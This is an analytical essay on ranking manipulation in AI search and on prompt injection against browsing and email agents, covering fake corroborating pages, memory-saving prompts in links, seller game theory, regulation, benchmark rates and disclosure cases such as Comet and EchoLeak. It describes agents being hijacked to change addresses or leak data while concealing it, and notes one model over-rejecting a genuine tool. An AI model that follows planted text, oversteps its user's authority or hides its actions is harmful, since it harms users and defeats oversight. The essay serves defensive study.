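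Advertising revenue probably explains why voluntary compliance failed, but GPC threatens the same revenue and some businesses now honour it. The law has made ignoring the signal more expensive, though perhaps not expensive enough. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year by selling the data of people who have opted out, and has a 10% chance each year of paying a penalty the size of Disney's $2.75 million. The expected penalty is $275,000 a year, so the company still profits by ignoring the opt-outs unless legal costs and damage to its reputation make up the difference.

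## Manipulating recommendations in AI search

A seller deciding whether to manipulate rankings has much the same incentives as a company deciding whether to ignore opt-outs. A recommendation from an AI search system can bring in customers, misleading pages cost little to produce, and penalties have so far been small. A seller that doesn't manipulate rankings may also lose customers to competitors that do.

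### From a question to a recommendation

Suppose someone asks an AI search system for a quiet dehumidifier for a damp basement. The system retrieves a list of pages with their titles and short summaries, and may reorder the list before passing text from the most promising pages to the model. The model then writes a single answer, which might name two products.

Users of an ordinary search engine compare the pages themselves, but in AI search the model does most of the comparing. Hu (2025) notes in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* that manipulation in ordinary search mainly moves one page up or down, while in AI search the passages share one input, so text on one page can also change how the model judges the others.

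A manipulation can fail at any of these stages. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin and others on a small model. Across 200 trials, one type of manipulation survived the first search in 91%, survived the reordering in 62.5%, and affected the final answer in 48%.

Marketers call the work of getting a company into these answers generative engine optimisation (GEO). Much of it is harmless. For example, a manufacturer that lists its dehumidifier's noise level in a plain table helps both the model and the buyer. Inventing a laboratory test is clearly cheating. Cases in between are more difficult, such as when a manufacturer pays for ten accurate articles that all leave out the noise level.

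Qian and colleagues say that content manipulates a ranking when it changes which products the system includes or favours, against the user's stated criteria, while the facts about the products stay the same. Under this definition, the ten articles are manipulation if they get a loud machine recommended to someone who asked for a quiet one. But people rarely state all their criteria, and few would think to add that they don't want recommendations based on paid praise. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes four legal tests: whether the practice is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. The ten articles would fail the transparency test if they didn't disclose the payment.

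### Link spam and "nofollow"

Ordinary search engines have dealt with ranking manipulation for decades. Google treated a link to a page as a sign that the page was worth reading, so spammers posted links to their own sites in blog comments and forums. This raised their sites' rankings and left blog owners to remove the spam.

In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN Search announced that they would support "nofollow", a tag that a website can add to a link to keep it from raising the linked page's search ranking. Makers of blogging software set their products to add the tag automatically to links in comments, so most bloggers didn't have to do anything.

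The three rivals could agree easily because none of them gained from comment spam and the tag required little of them. The tag also avoided the weakness of P3P, in which websites described their own conduct, because a blogger has no reason to vouch falsely for a stranger's link.

This is less true of links that a website sells, since the buyer often wants the ranking credit. Google allows paid links only if they carry a "nofollow" or "sponsored" tag, and a site that breaks its spam rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Those rules still list comment spam two decades after the agreement. The tag reduced the reward for spamming, but posting a comment takes almost no effort or money.

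A similar tag for AI search would be harder to design. A search engine loses little by ignoring links in comments, but a model that ignored everything strangers wrote would miss the reviews and forum posts in which buyers complain about the noise.

### False evidence works better than hidden commands

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr were the first to describe ranking manipulation in AI search as a dilemma among rivals. Each seller gains by manipulating the model, but the answers get worse for everyone when all sellers do it. According to Hu, their direct manipulations succeeded in about 95 to 100% of trials in some search settings, while text on outside pages succeeded in at most about 25%. They also manipulated the descriptions of plugins, the add-on tools a chatbot can choose between, and in some cases raised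 the rate at which the model chose their plugin from 0% to above 90%.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 13 newer models. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each one chose a brand that a manipulator might want the model to recommend. They then saved ten real Google results for each question and replaced the top one or top three with fabricated pages. Another LLM judged whether the final answer recommended the brand.

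| Manipulation | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search summary only | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake institution, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

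Hidden commands hardly worked, although most surveys of the web count them. Visible pages with false evidence worked much better. Success rose with the number of different sources that supported the brand, but repeating the same source or ranking it higher in the search results made no difference. Several fake websites therefore help a manipulator more than one prominent page does. They are also easy to produce, since Chen, Ren and colleagues wrote most of their fake pages with a small OpenAI model.

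Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted brand, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. These rates would be lower on the open web, because the test guaranteed that the fake pages appeared in the top results, and a real manipulator would first have to get them there. The gap between models suggests that a developer's choices strongly affect how easily its model can be manipulated.

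Adding a prompt that told models to check their sources made manipulation succeed less often but didn't stop it entirely. Models can also be too suspicious. In a side test about add-on skills for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine system, in 8 of 10 cases that contained no manipulation, while two GPT models accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases. A model that distrusts every unfamiliar name protects its users from fake brands but makes it harder for honest new companies to compete.

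Honest website operators use llms.txt files to give AI systems a summary of their site and a list of useful links, but these files can also be used to mislead models. Qian and colleagues gave a model misleading llms.txt files along with ordinary evidence, and the model adopted the false claim in at least 21 of 24 cases. When they removed the prose and left only the links, they found no clear case of the model adopting the false claim. The danger is mostly hypothetical for now, because in a set of about 38,000 domains with such a file, 97% received no request for it in May 2026.

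### Instructions in an assistant's memory

An instruction that an assistant saves to its memory can keep affecting its answers for months, whereas a fake review has to reach the model again with every search. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft described in February 2026 use such instructions to promote the companies behind them. Each button links to an assistant, and the link's web address contains a prompt. When a visitor clicks the button, the assistant receives the prompt as if the visitor had typed it.

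Microsoft found the prompts by examining links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. Every case came from a real business, including one that sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do serious harm. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the links or how often an assistant saved the instruction. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier examples no longer worked. The findings are good evidence that ordinary companies will try this, but they don't show how much the prompts have changed recommendations.

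Microsoft's Copilot filters known injection patterns, tries to separate the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. The separation is difficult here because clicking a company's link enters its prompt as if the user had written it. An assistant could instead ask the user before saving anything from a prompt that arrived in a link, which would take a few seconds.

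Microsoft also advises people to ask their assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation may reveal a crude instruction, but it is a weak check on false evidence. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that models rated their own manipulated answers as much more credible than an independent judge did.

### Can rivals restrain each other?

Hu uses game theory to study when sellers would refrain from manipulating rankings without outside pressure. Two sellers offer identical products and share a market worth 1 in each period. Both decide at the same time whether to manipulate the AI search system, which costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they share a market worth only β, because the system's answers become less reliable and users lose trust in them.

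The table gives one seller's average payoff for β = 0.4, c = 0.1 and p = 0.5.

| Who manipulates | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither seller | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Only this seller | (1 + p)/2 − c | 0.65 |
| Only the rival | (1 − p)/2 | 0.25 |
| Both sellers | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.325 |

In a single period, a seller does better by manipulating whatever the rival does. It gets 0.65 instead of 0.50 if the rival doesn't manipulate, and 0.325 instead of 0.25 if the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both sellers manipulate, each gets 0.325 when they could have had 0.50.

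The sellers meet again in the next period, which may change their behaviour. Suppose each holds back until the other manipulates, and then retaliates forever. A seller who manipulates first gains 0.15 once and loses 0.175 in every later period. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. Both sellers hold back if

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

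In the example, this is 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. A seller who values next period's dollar at 46 cents or more will hold back.

Manipulation is often cheaper than this. Hu cites an experiment with computing costs of about $15 to $450. If a seller has $5,000 of profit at stake in a period, spending $50 on manipulation gives a c of 0.01. The threshold then rises to 0.48/0.65, or about 0.74, because the first seller to manipulate gains more and the later conflict costs less.

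If the developer improves its defences so that p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the threshold rises again, from 0.74 to 0.79. The one-time gain from manipulating falls from 0.24 to 0.14, but the loss from retaliation in each later period falls by a larger proportion, from 0.085 to 0.037. The threshold does not drop below 0.74 again until p is about 0.09. If c is 0.1, however, the same defence lowers the threshold from 0.46 to 0.28. A partial defence can therefore weaken restraint when c is low and strengthen it when c is high.

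This is not a good reason to avoid partial defences, because a defence reduces the damage if the sellers would manipulate anyway. It cuts the expected loss from degraded answers, (1 − β)p², from 15% of the market to about 5%.

The result also assumes that retaliation never ends. Hu considers a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, in which the rival retaliates once and then stops. The threshold becomes 1 − 2c/p. With c at 0.01, the same defence lowers the threshold from 0.96 to 0.93, so the paradox disappears. But restraint is harder to sustain under tit-for-tat, because a single round of retaliation is a much weaker deterrent.

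Some defences do not change the incentive to manipulate. If sellers can choose how strong a manipulation to use, with δ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and a flat cost of 0.01, the most profitable success rate is about 56%, so a defence that lowers the highest achievable rate from 90% to 60% has no effect. Sellers avoid stronger manipulations here because the rival is assumed to retaliate with equal strength. A seller with better tools than its rival would have less reason to avoid them.

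### Why restraint is unlikely in practice

The thresholds look easy to meet if a period is a month, because an established company values next month's profit almost as much as this month's. Such a company should hold back even when the threshold is 0.96. But Microsoft found 31 companies that did not hold back, which suggests that the model leaves out something important.

One weakness is the assumption that each seller sees what the other did. Hu acknowledges that real sellers usually see only rankings, citations, traffic and changes in the answers, and treats perfect monitoring as the best case for restraint. If a dehumidifier disappears from the recommendations, its manufacturer can't easily tell whether a rival cheated or made a better machine, or whether the developer updated the model. If the manufacturer wrongly blames a rival and retaliates, it would start the conflict that both wanted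 to avoid.

The formula also covers only two sellers. Hu extends the analysis to larger groups, but restraint seems much less plausible in a market with fifty. A manipulator would take a little business from each of the others, so none would have much reason to respond, and any that did would also hurt the honest sellers. Hu's results for unequal sellers also suggest this, since restraint depends on the seller for whom manipulation is cheapest or most effective. A brand that expects to disappear within weeks also has little reason to care what happens next month.

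Raising the cost of manipulation, c, is more reliable in the model because it always makes restraint easier. Hu suggests penalties that apply even when a manipulation fails. A recurring cost also works better than a one-time cost. In the original example, the threshold is 0.46 if sellers pay 0.1 every time but 0.67 if they pay it only once, such as to buy software.

### Penalties from search companies

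Search companies can penalise manipulation by websites that need their traffic. In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover the AI-written answers in its search results, and the policies now name attempts to manipulate AI responses as a form of spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the clarification applied existing rules rather than adding new ones. The change received attention partly because of a BBC investigation, summarised in Ticong's *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026), which found that misleading pages could influence answers from Google and other major chatbots.

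Google prohibits hidden text, cloaking and the mass production of pages made mainly to influence rankings. It uses automated systems, and sometimes human reviewers, to find violations. Software can detect white text on a white background fairly easily, but fake pages that seem to agree with one another are harder to recognise. Such pages were among the most effective manipulations in the test by Chen, Ren and colleagues. Google permits text that only screen readers can access if it is meant to help their users. This exception is sensible, but some AI agents read the same outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers.

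Such penalties, like reputation scores for domains, work poorly against a single fake review on a large forum. A Google penalty also doesn't remove a page from other AI developers' search indexes.

Microsoft treated the memory prompts mainly as a security problem. It blocked known patterns and told security teams how to search for the links, but it left the companies' names out of the examples it published. The 31 companies therefore faced few consequences, at least publicly. Naming them would have been a stronger deterrent and required no new law, although Microsoft would have needed to be sure that each company knew what its marketing software was doing.

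### China's cases against paid recommendations

China has gone further than any search company by punishing firms that sell ranking manipulation. On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer rights programme exposed the trade. *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features and used software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly. CGTN (2026), which belongs to the same broadcaster, reported that companies could pay to make almost any product prominent in major models' answers.

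*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported warnings from regulators soon afterwards. The wristband articles influenced what the models found when they searched, which is ranking manipulation. Chinese media often call the practice "poisoning", but it is data poisoning only if such articles also end up in a model's training data.

Regulators then fined two GEO firms, as ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) describes. In June, the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district announced a fine of 50,000 yuan (about $7,400) for a firm that had invented figures about itself on its website, including a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. The regulator said this interfered with the normal operation of AI search products. In October, Shenzhen's regulator announced a fine of the same size for a small firm that had tested what models tend to cite, made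 up industry scores and posted them on several social platforms. The Shenzhen regulator classified this as false advertising.

In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, distinguish the evidence needed for these two charges. To prove false advertising, a regulator has to show that the claims were false or misleading, but not necessarily that an AI system cited them or that a customer believed them. To prove interference with an AI system, the regulator needs evidence of the technical method and its effect. An answer that contains a false claim isn't enough, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Chen and Zhu suggest repeated tests over time, along with records of what the firm published and where.

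A charge of false advertising therefore avoids much of the difficulty of tracing a bad recommendation to its cause. It works for the invented scores but less well for the ten accurate articles that don't mention the noise. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi argue that a selective campaign can still be deceptive, though they think regulators will have to judge such cases on the evidence. They would hold a client responsible for fakes it ordered or knowingly allowed, and a GEO firm responsible for fakes it invented or knowingly helped to spread. An AI developer that cited the fakes would not be automatically liable or automatically exempt.

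*AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) describes another case, in which a Hangzhou court ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for using AI to mass-produce fake endorsements on it. The case concerned posts rather than chatbot answers, but AI search systems can retrieve such posts. A platform is better placed to sue than a user because it can examine the accounts involved and has its own business to protect.

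In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the trade had continued despite enforcement and that the exposé had made more people aware of it. Firms that once offered to influence a model's answers now advertised "source management" or more accurate recognition of a brand. An industry representative said that many clients were small or new brands that couldn't afford advertising on large platforms. Some of them may only want models to recognize their brands, so a workable rule has to leave them an honest way to achieve that.

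China also has voluntary standards for the industry. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) reports that they cover manipulation as well as how firms measure a client's visibility, write contracts and set prices. Such standards may help clients recognise dishonest offers, but they are less likely to restrain clients who are looking for such offers.

The fines alone are probably too small to deter much manipulation. If a firm has a 5% chance of a 50,000-yuan fine for each campaign, the expected cost is 2,500 yuan, or about $370, which the firm can easily add to the client's price. Bad publicity may cost the firm more, unless the firm reopens under another name.

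### Google's conflict of interest

Google has a strong reason to fight manipulation, since people may stop using its search engine if the answers are bad. But it also competes with publishers to sell advertising, so a rule against certain kinds of sponsored content could protect users and also push advertisers towards Google. Publishers can't easily leave Google, because many of them depend on it for visitors.

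Google's site reputation policy targets outside content that a website publishes mainly to benefit from the site's good ranking, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers that carried content from commercial partners. Google now lifts its penalties under this policy for search results in the European Economic Area, but not elsewhere. Within the area, it may rank the affected section separately from the rest of the site, and it promises publishers faster and more detailed answers to appeals, with access to outside dispute resolution.

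The policy gives no reason for the difference, but outside pressure is a plausible one. The concession also lets a real manipulator use the same appeals to delay a penalty.

Google states that its spam policies also apply to its own properties. A rule against white text on a white page leaves little room for favouritism, because anyone can check for it. There is much more room for favouritism when a rule depends on why a publisher created a page, and a publisher who disagrees with Google's judgement needs someone other than Google to hear the appeal.

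## Hijacked browsing agents and the reporting of flaws

An agent with access to a user's accounts can place an order, send an email or change a setting because of text on a web page, whereas a user who only gets a bad recommendation can still decide not to buy.

### From a planted review to an unwanted action

Suppose Maria asks her agent to reorder printer ink from a shop where she has an account. The agent opens the product page, where someone has written a review telling AI assistants that changing the delivery address is part of the ordering process. The model reads the review along with Maria's request and treats the change as a step in its task. The shop accepts the new address because the request comes from Maria's account. The agent then orders the ink and tells Maria only that the order went through.

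The attacker needed to be able to post a review but did not need a password. Anthropic considers browser agents especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document can contain instructions, and a misled agent can take many different actions.

Maria may not notice for days. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) treated this kind of concealment as part of the attack. They ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

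Millions of people now have such agents. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in its first month and a half. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases without a new request each time. Not everyone who sets up an agent uses it, but an attacker who posts one review can now expect some agents to read it.

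### Defences from the model to the shop

Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, as OpenAI did for Atlas. OpenAI now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model trained to resist injection can learn to recognise familiar attacks without learning what its user has authorised. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared an ordinary Llama model with SecAlign, a version that Meta had trained to resist injection. When the user asked only for a summary of some emails, and the emails invited the assistant to send a reply, the ordinary model sent one in about half of the cases and SecAlign did so in 85 to 88%. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people,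 neither model sent anything, but SecAlign flagged only 55% of them as suspicious, compared with 90% for the ordinary model. SecAlign is only one open model, and OpenAI's results point the other way, so this comparison does not show that training generally backfires.

Developers can add filters around the model. Anthropic's products check incoming content for injections before the model acts on it, and in some settings a second filter checks the action the model proposes. But a filter that examines only the incoming text can't verify a claim of permission without access to what the user said. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters on pairs of emails that contained no suspicious words and differed in a single clause. One email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that a reply would be fine. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where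 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. One model receives only Maria's request and writes a plan to open the shop, find the ink and order it. Another reads the page and supplies details such as the price. The review can't add a step because the planning model never reads it. However, the plan fails if the shop has discontinued the ink and the page recommends a replacement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the research, rates such isolation as effective but notes that agents then have more difficulty combining information from different sources.

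Developers can also limit what the agent may do, whatever the model outputs. David C relays a rule from a discussion between two programmers that a model should have no more privileges while processing someone's text than that person has. An agent reading a stranger's review could not change Maria's address, because the stranger couldn't. Strictly applied, the rule would also stop the agent from ordering the ink after reading the reviews. The agent would have to skip the reviews, hand the order to a part of the system that hadn't read them, or ask Maria.

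The shop can remove hidden text and commands from reviews, and it can ask Maria to confirm a new address on her phone. The confirmation works even when the agent has been hijacked. It also protects against ordinary account theft, so the shop may already have a reason to pay for it. A forum has less reason to act, since it would mostly be protecting other companies' users.

### What users approve

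An approval request is useful only if it shows the detail that matters. Maria might have stopped the attack if the agent had asked, "Change your delivery address?", but probably not if it had asked, "Continue with the order?"

OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which lists actions that require the user's approval. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data hardly changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The tests covered mistakes in general, not just those caused by planted text, and they did not measure how carefully users read the approval requests.

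Evidence about how people supervise agents comes mainly from programmers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Neither figure proves carelessness, since most requests are legitimate and the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they were watching it differently. Still, someone who approves nearly everything is unlikely to study each request closely, and a shopper may find it harder than a programmer to spot a bad one.

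Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. It uses a filter to block potentially dangerous actions, so the user has fewer requests to judge. This probably makes sense if people approve almost everything anyway, but it moves the decision back to a system that the developer controls and an attacker can study.

Users can also state limits in advance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios, none involving an attacker, in which a colleague's email combined a task the assistant was allowed to do with an outside message it wasn't allowed to send. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34% of scenarios, and the older GPT-5.2 did so in 65%. When the user added a sentence saying that outside communication needed their approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2. However, a user has to think of the right sentence before knowing what the emails contain.

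### Success rates and why they are hard to compare

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra both appeared in early September 2026, and both companies have since released newer models. Each card includes results from Gray Swan, which ran the competition and tests new models by replaying attacks that succeeded in such events.

| Test | Model | What the rate measures | Attack success |
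|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 Astra | Individual attacks | 0.21% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | Individual attempts | 9.3%, or 2.1% with injection filters |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | Individual attempts | 56.9%, or 12.8% with injection filters |
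| Controlling a computer screen | Claude Fable 5.1 | Individual attempts | 0.07%, with or without injection filters |
| Browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | Individual attempts | 2.6%, or 0% with filters on both content and actions |

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker with k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

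1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.5% per attempt would become 7% after 15 attempts and 63% after 200. Real attempts are not independent. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in one screen-control test succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would have reached practically 100%. Evidently, every attack fails in some scenarios, while in others one succeeds quickly.

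The attacker's strength matters even more. Fable 5.1's rate in coding rose from 9.3% to 56.9% on the same 40 scenarios when Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because the attacker practises on the scenarios it is scored on and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker rarely has either advantage, but the lower figure is no more accurate than the higher one.

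When an attack succeeds, the model that failed may not be the one named on the product. If a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to 95% of the requests in the first coding test, and no attack succeeded in the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be very robust, or the filter may have left it with the easier requests. For someone using the product, the attack success rate across both models is what matters.

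The risk also depends on which model a customer pays for. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's result for Sol, a cheaper model in the GPT-6 family. If Sol and Astra were given the same test, attacks succeed against Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra.

Gray Swan's collection comes closest to a common benchmark, but it changes over time, as it should. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version, according to The Decoder. In September it scored 4.8%, after Anthropic's results were expanded to cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported on slightly different selections from the collection, with different safeguards running. The gap between 1.0% and 8.5% is probably too large for these differences to explain fully, but it doesn't mean that Astra is eight times as dangerous to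 use.

A low score can also mean that the test missed the attacks that work. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, such as whether an attack takes effect at once or changes the agent's memory. It found that nine widely used benchmarks together left 13% of the pairwise combinations untested. Security vendors have a commercial reason to find what others miss. According to PromptArmor, its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

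OpenAI sent Dots 16,600 malicious emails in 100 simulated inboxes, and none succeeded. If the emails were independent trials, a true success rate of up to about 0.018% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials) would still be consistent with this result. At that rate, if ten million users each received one such email, about 1,800 of them would be hijacked. Emails in the same inbox are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. OpenAI's human testers did find attacks that worked, though these usually needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

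### Can developers fix the flaw?

The success rate of attacks on browsing agents has fallen quickly. In an Anthropic browser test that VentureBeat describes, it fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with them. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that the problem might be solved for browsers. In Anthropic's next browser test, with 110 scenarios, 2.1% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards.

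David C doubts that better results of this kind will lead to a complete fix. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone else. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is making the request. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable way to make that check. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

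Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a different argument, which would apply even to a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data. Suppose someone emails an employee's agent to ask for a $400 travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email contains a factual claim rather than a command, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether the claim is true.

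The proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker invented it. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability q in both. It wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − q and wrongly pays the attacker with probability q. These error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show such identical situations must always exist. The agent could look up the approval in the company's records or ask the department head, and the two cases would no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect some unverifiable claims to remain because attackers can keep inventing new ones and each method of checking covers only some of them.

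Defence is still possible despite the trade-off, because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose one such email in 100 is fraudulent, and refusing an honest request wastes $10 of staff time. If each request is for $400, paying them all loses an average of $4 per email, while refusing them all loses $9.90, so the agent should pay. If each is for $40,000, paying loses an average of $400 per email, so the agent should refuse or check. An attacker who learns the threshold will send many small requests, so the company would also need to limit the total paid.

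In experiments, false context can work very well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model and revise each one after seeing the assistant's response. The user had not authorised any replies. The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases and the revised ones in 96.7%, mostly by making it appear that the user had already agreed. OpenAI later ran a comparable test on Dots, in which an automated attacker also revised its emails after each failure, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded. The agents, attackers and rules differed, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that the 96.7% rate reflects a particular design in early 2026 rather than a permanent limit.

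Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that security should depend more on the design of the whole system. In their architecture, one component turns the user's request into a plan, which lists the steps, and a policy, which lists what the agent may do while carrying them out. A second component checks both. A third proposes each action, and a fourth blocks any action that the policy forbids. For Maria's order, the policy might allow one purchase under $60, sent to the address already on file.

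A fixed policy is safest, but Xiang and colleagues think it would make a general-purpose agent too rigid, since the agent often can't know in advance what it will need. The system has to update its plan when something goes wrong, which lets outside text influence the plan again. Xiang and colleagues would let an LLM judge proposed changes, but show it only a short, structured description of each one instead of the raw web page. A person would decide when the user's wishes are ambiguous.

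They also explain why simpler designs can look better than they are. In AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, so a rigid system loses few points. The benchmarks they examined also use fixed attacks, so a defence can score well even if a determined attacker could get around it.

Whether prompt injection can be fixed depends on the agent's job. If a shopping agent only needs to send ink to its user's home, ordinary software can enforce that limit and block a false delivery address. An agent that manages a company's correspondence has to act on strangers' claims to be useful, and some of those claims will be false. Human assistants have the same problem, and companies deal with it through spending limits and second signatures.

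### How software companies handle flaws

Since some attacks will succeed, developers need to hear about them. Software companies mostly rely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and agrees to wait before publishing, often for 90 days. The company repairs the flaw, and then both sides publish. The wait gives users some protection, and it has a deadline so that the company has a reason to hurry.

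Many published flaws receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The CVE programme began in 1999, when different security products used different names for the same flaw. A number such as CVE-2025-32711 lets a company's security staff match a warning to a product they use and check whether a fix exists.

Publicly disclosing flaws seems to push vendors to fix them sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products and enforces a deadline for fixing them, reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to do so in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

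This system suits flaws that someone can reproduce, that belong to a particular product version, and that stay fixed. Injection flaws often have none of these properties.

### Comet and EchoLeak

Comet is Perplexity's AI browser. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet passed the text of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's request. They showed that a comment on Reddit could make Comet reveal a user's email address and a login code when the user had asked only for a summary.

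Brave reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity introduced a fix within two days, but Brave tested it and found it incomplete. By mid-August the flaw appeared to be closed, and Brave published its findings on August 20. Further testing showed that the flaw was still not fully fixed, so Brave reported it again. In October Brave published a second finding, in which Comet picked up instructions from screenshot text that a person could barely see.

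EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing planted instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential data out of the company. Cross stresses that the victim didn't have to interact with the attack.

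The security company Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The details became public in June, and Microsoft knew of no customers who had been attacked through the flaw.

EchoLeak fits the traditional process much better. Microsoft controlled the assistant, the document search and much of the route by which data could leave, so it could block that route even if the model could still be manipulated. Comet's agent could act on almost any website where the user was logged in, so there was no single route to block.

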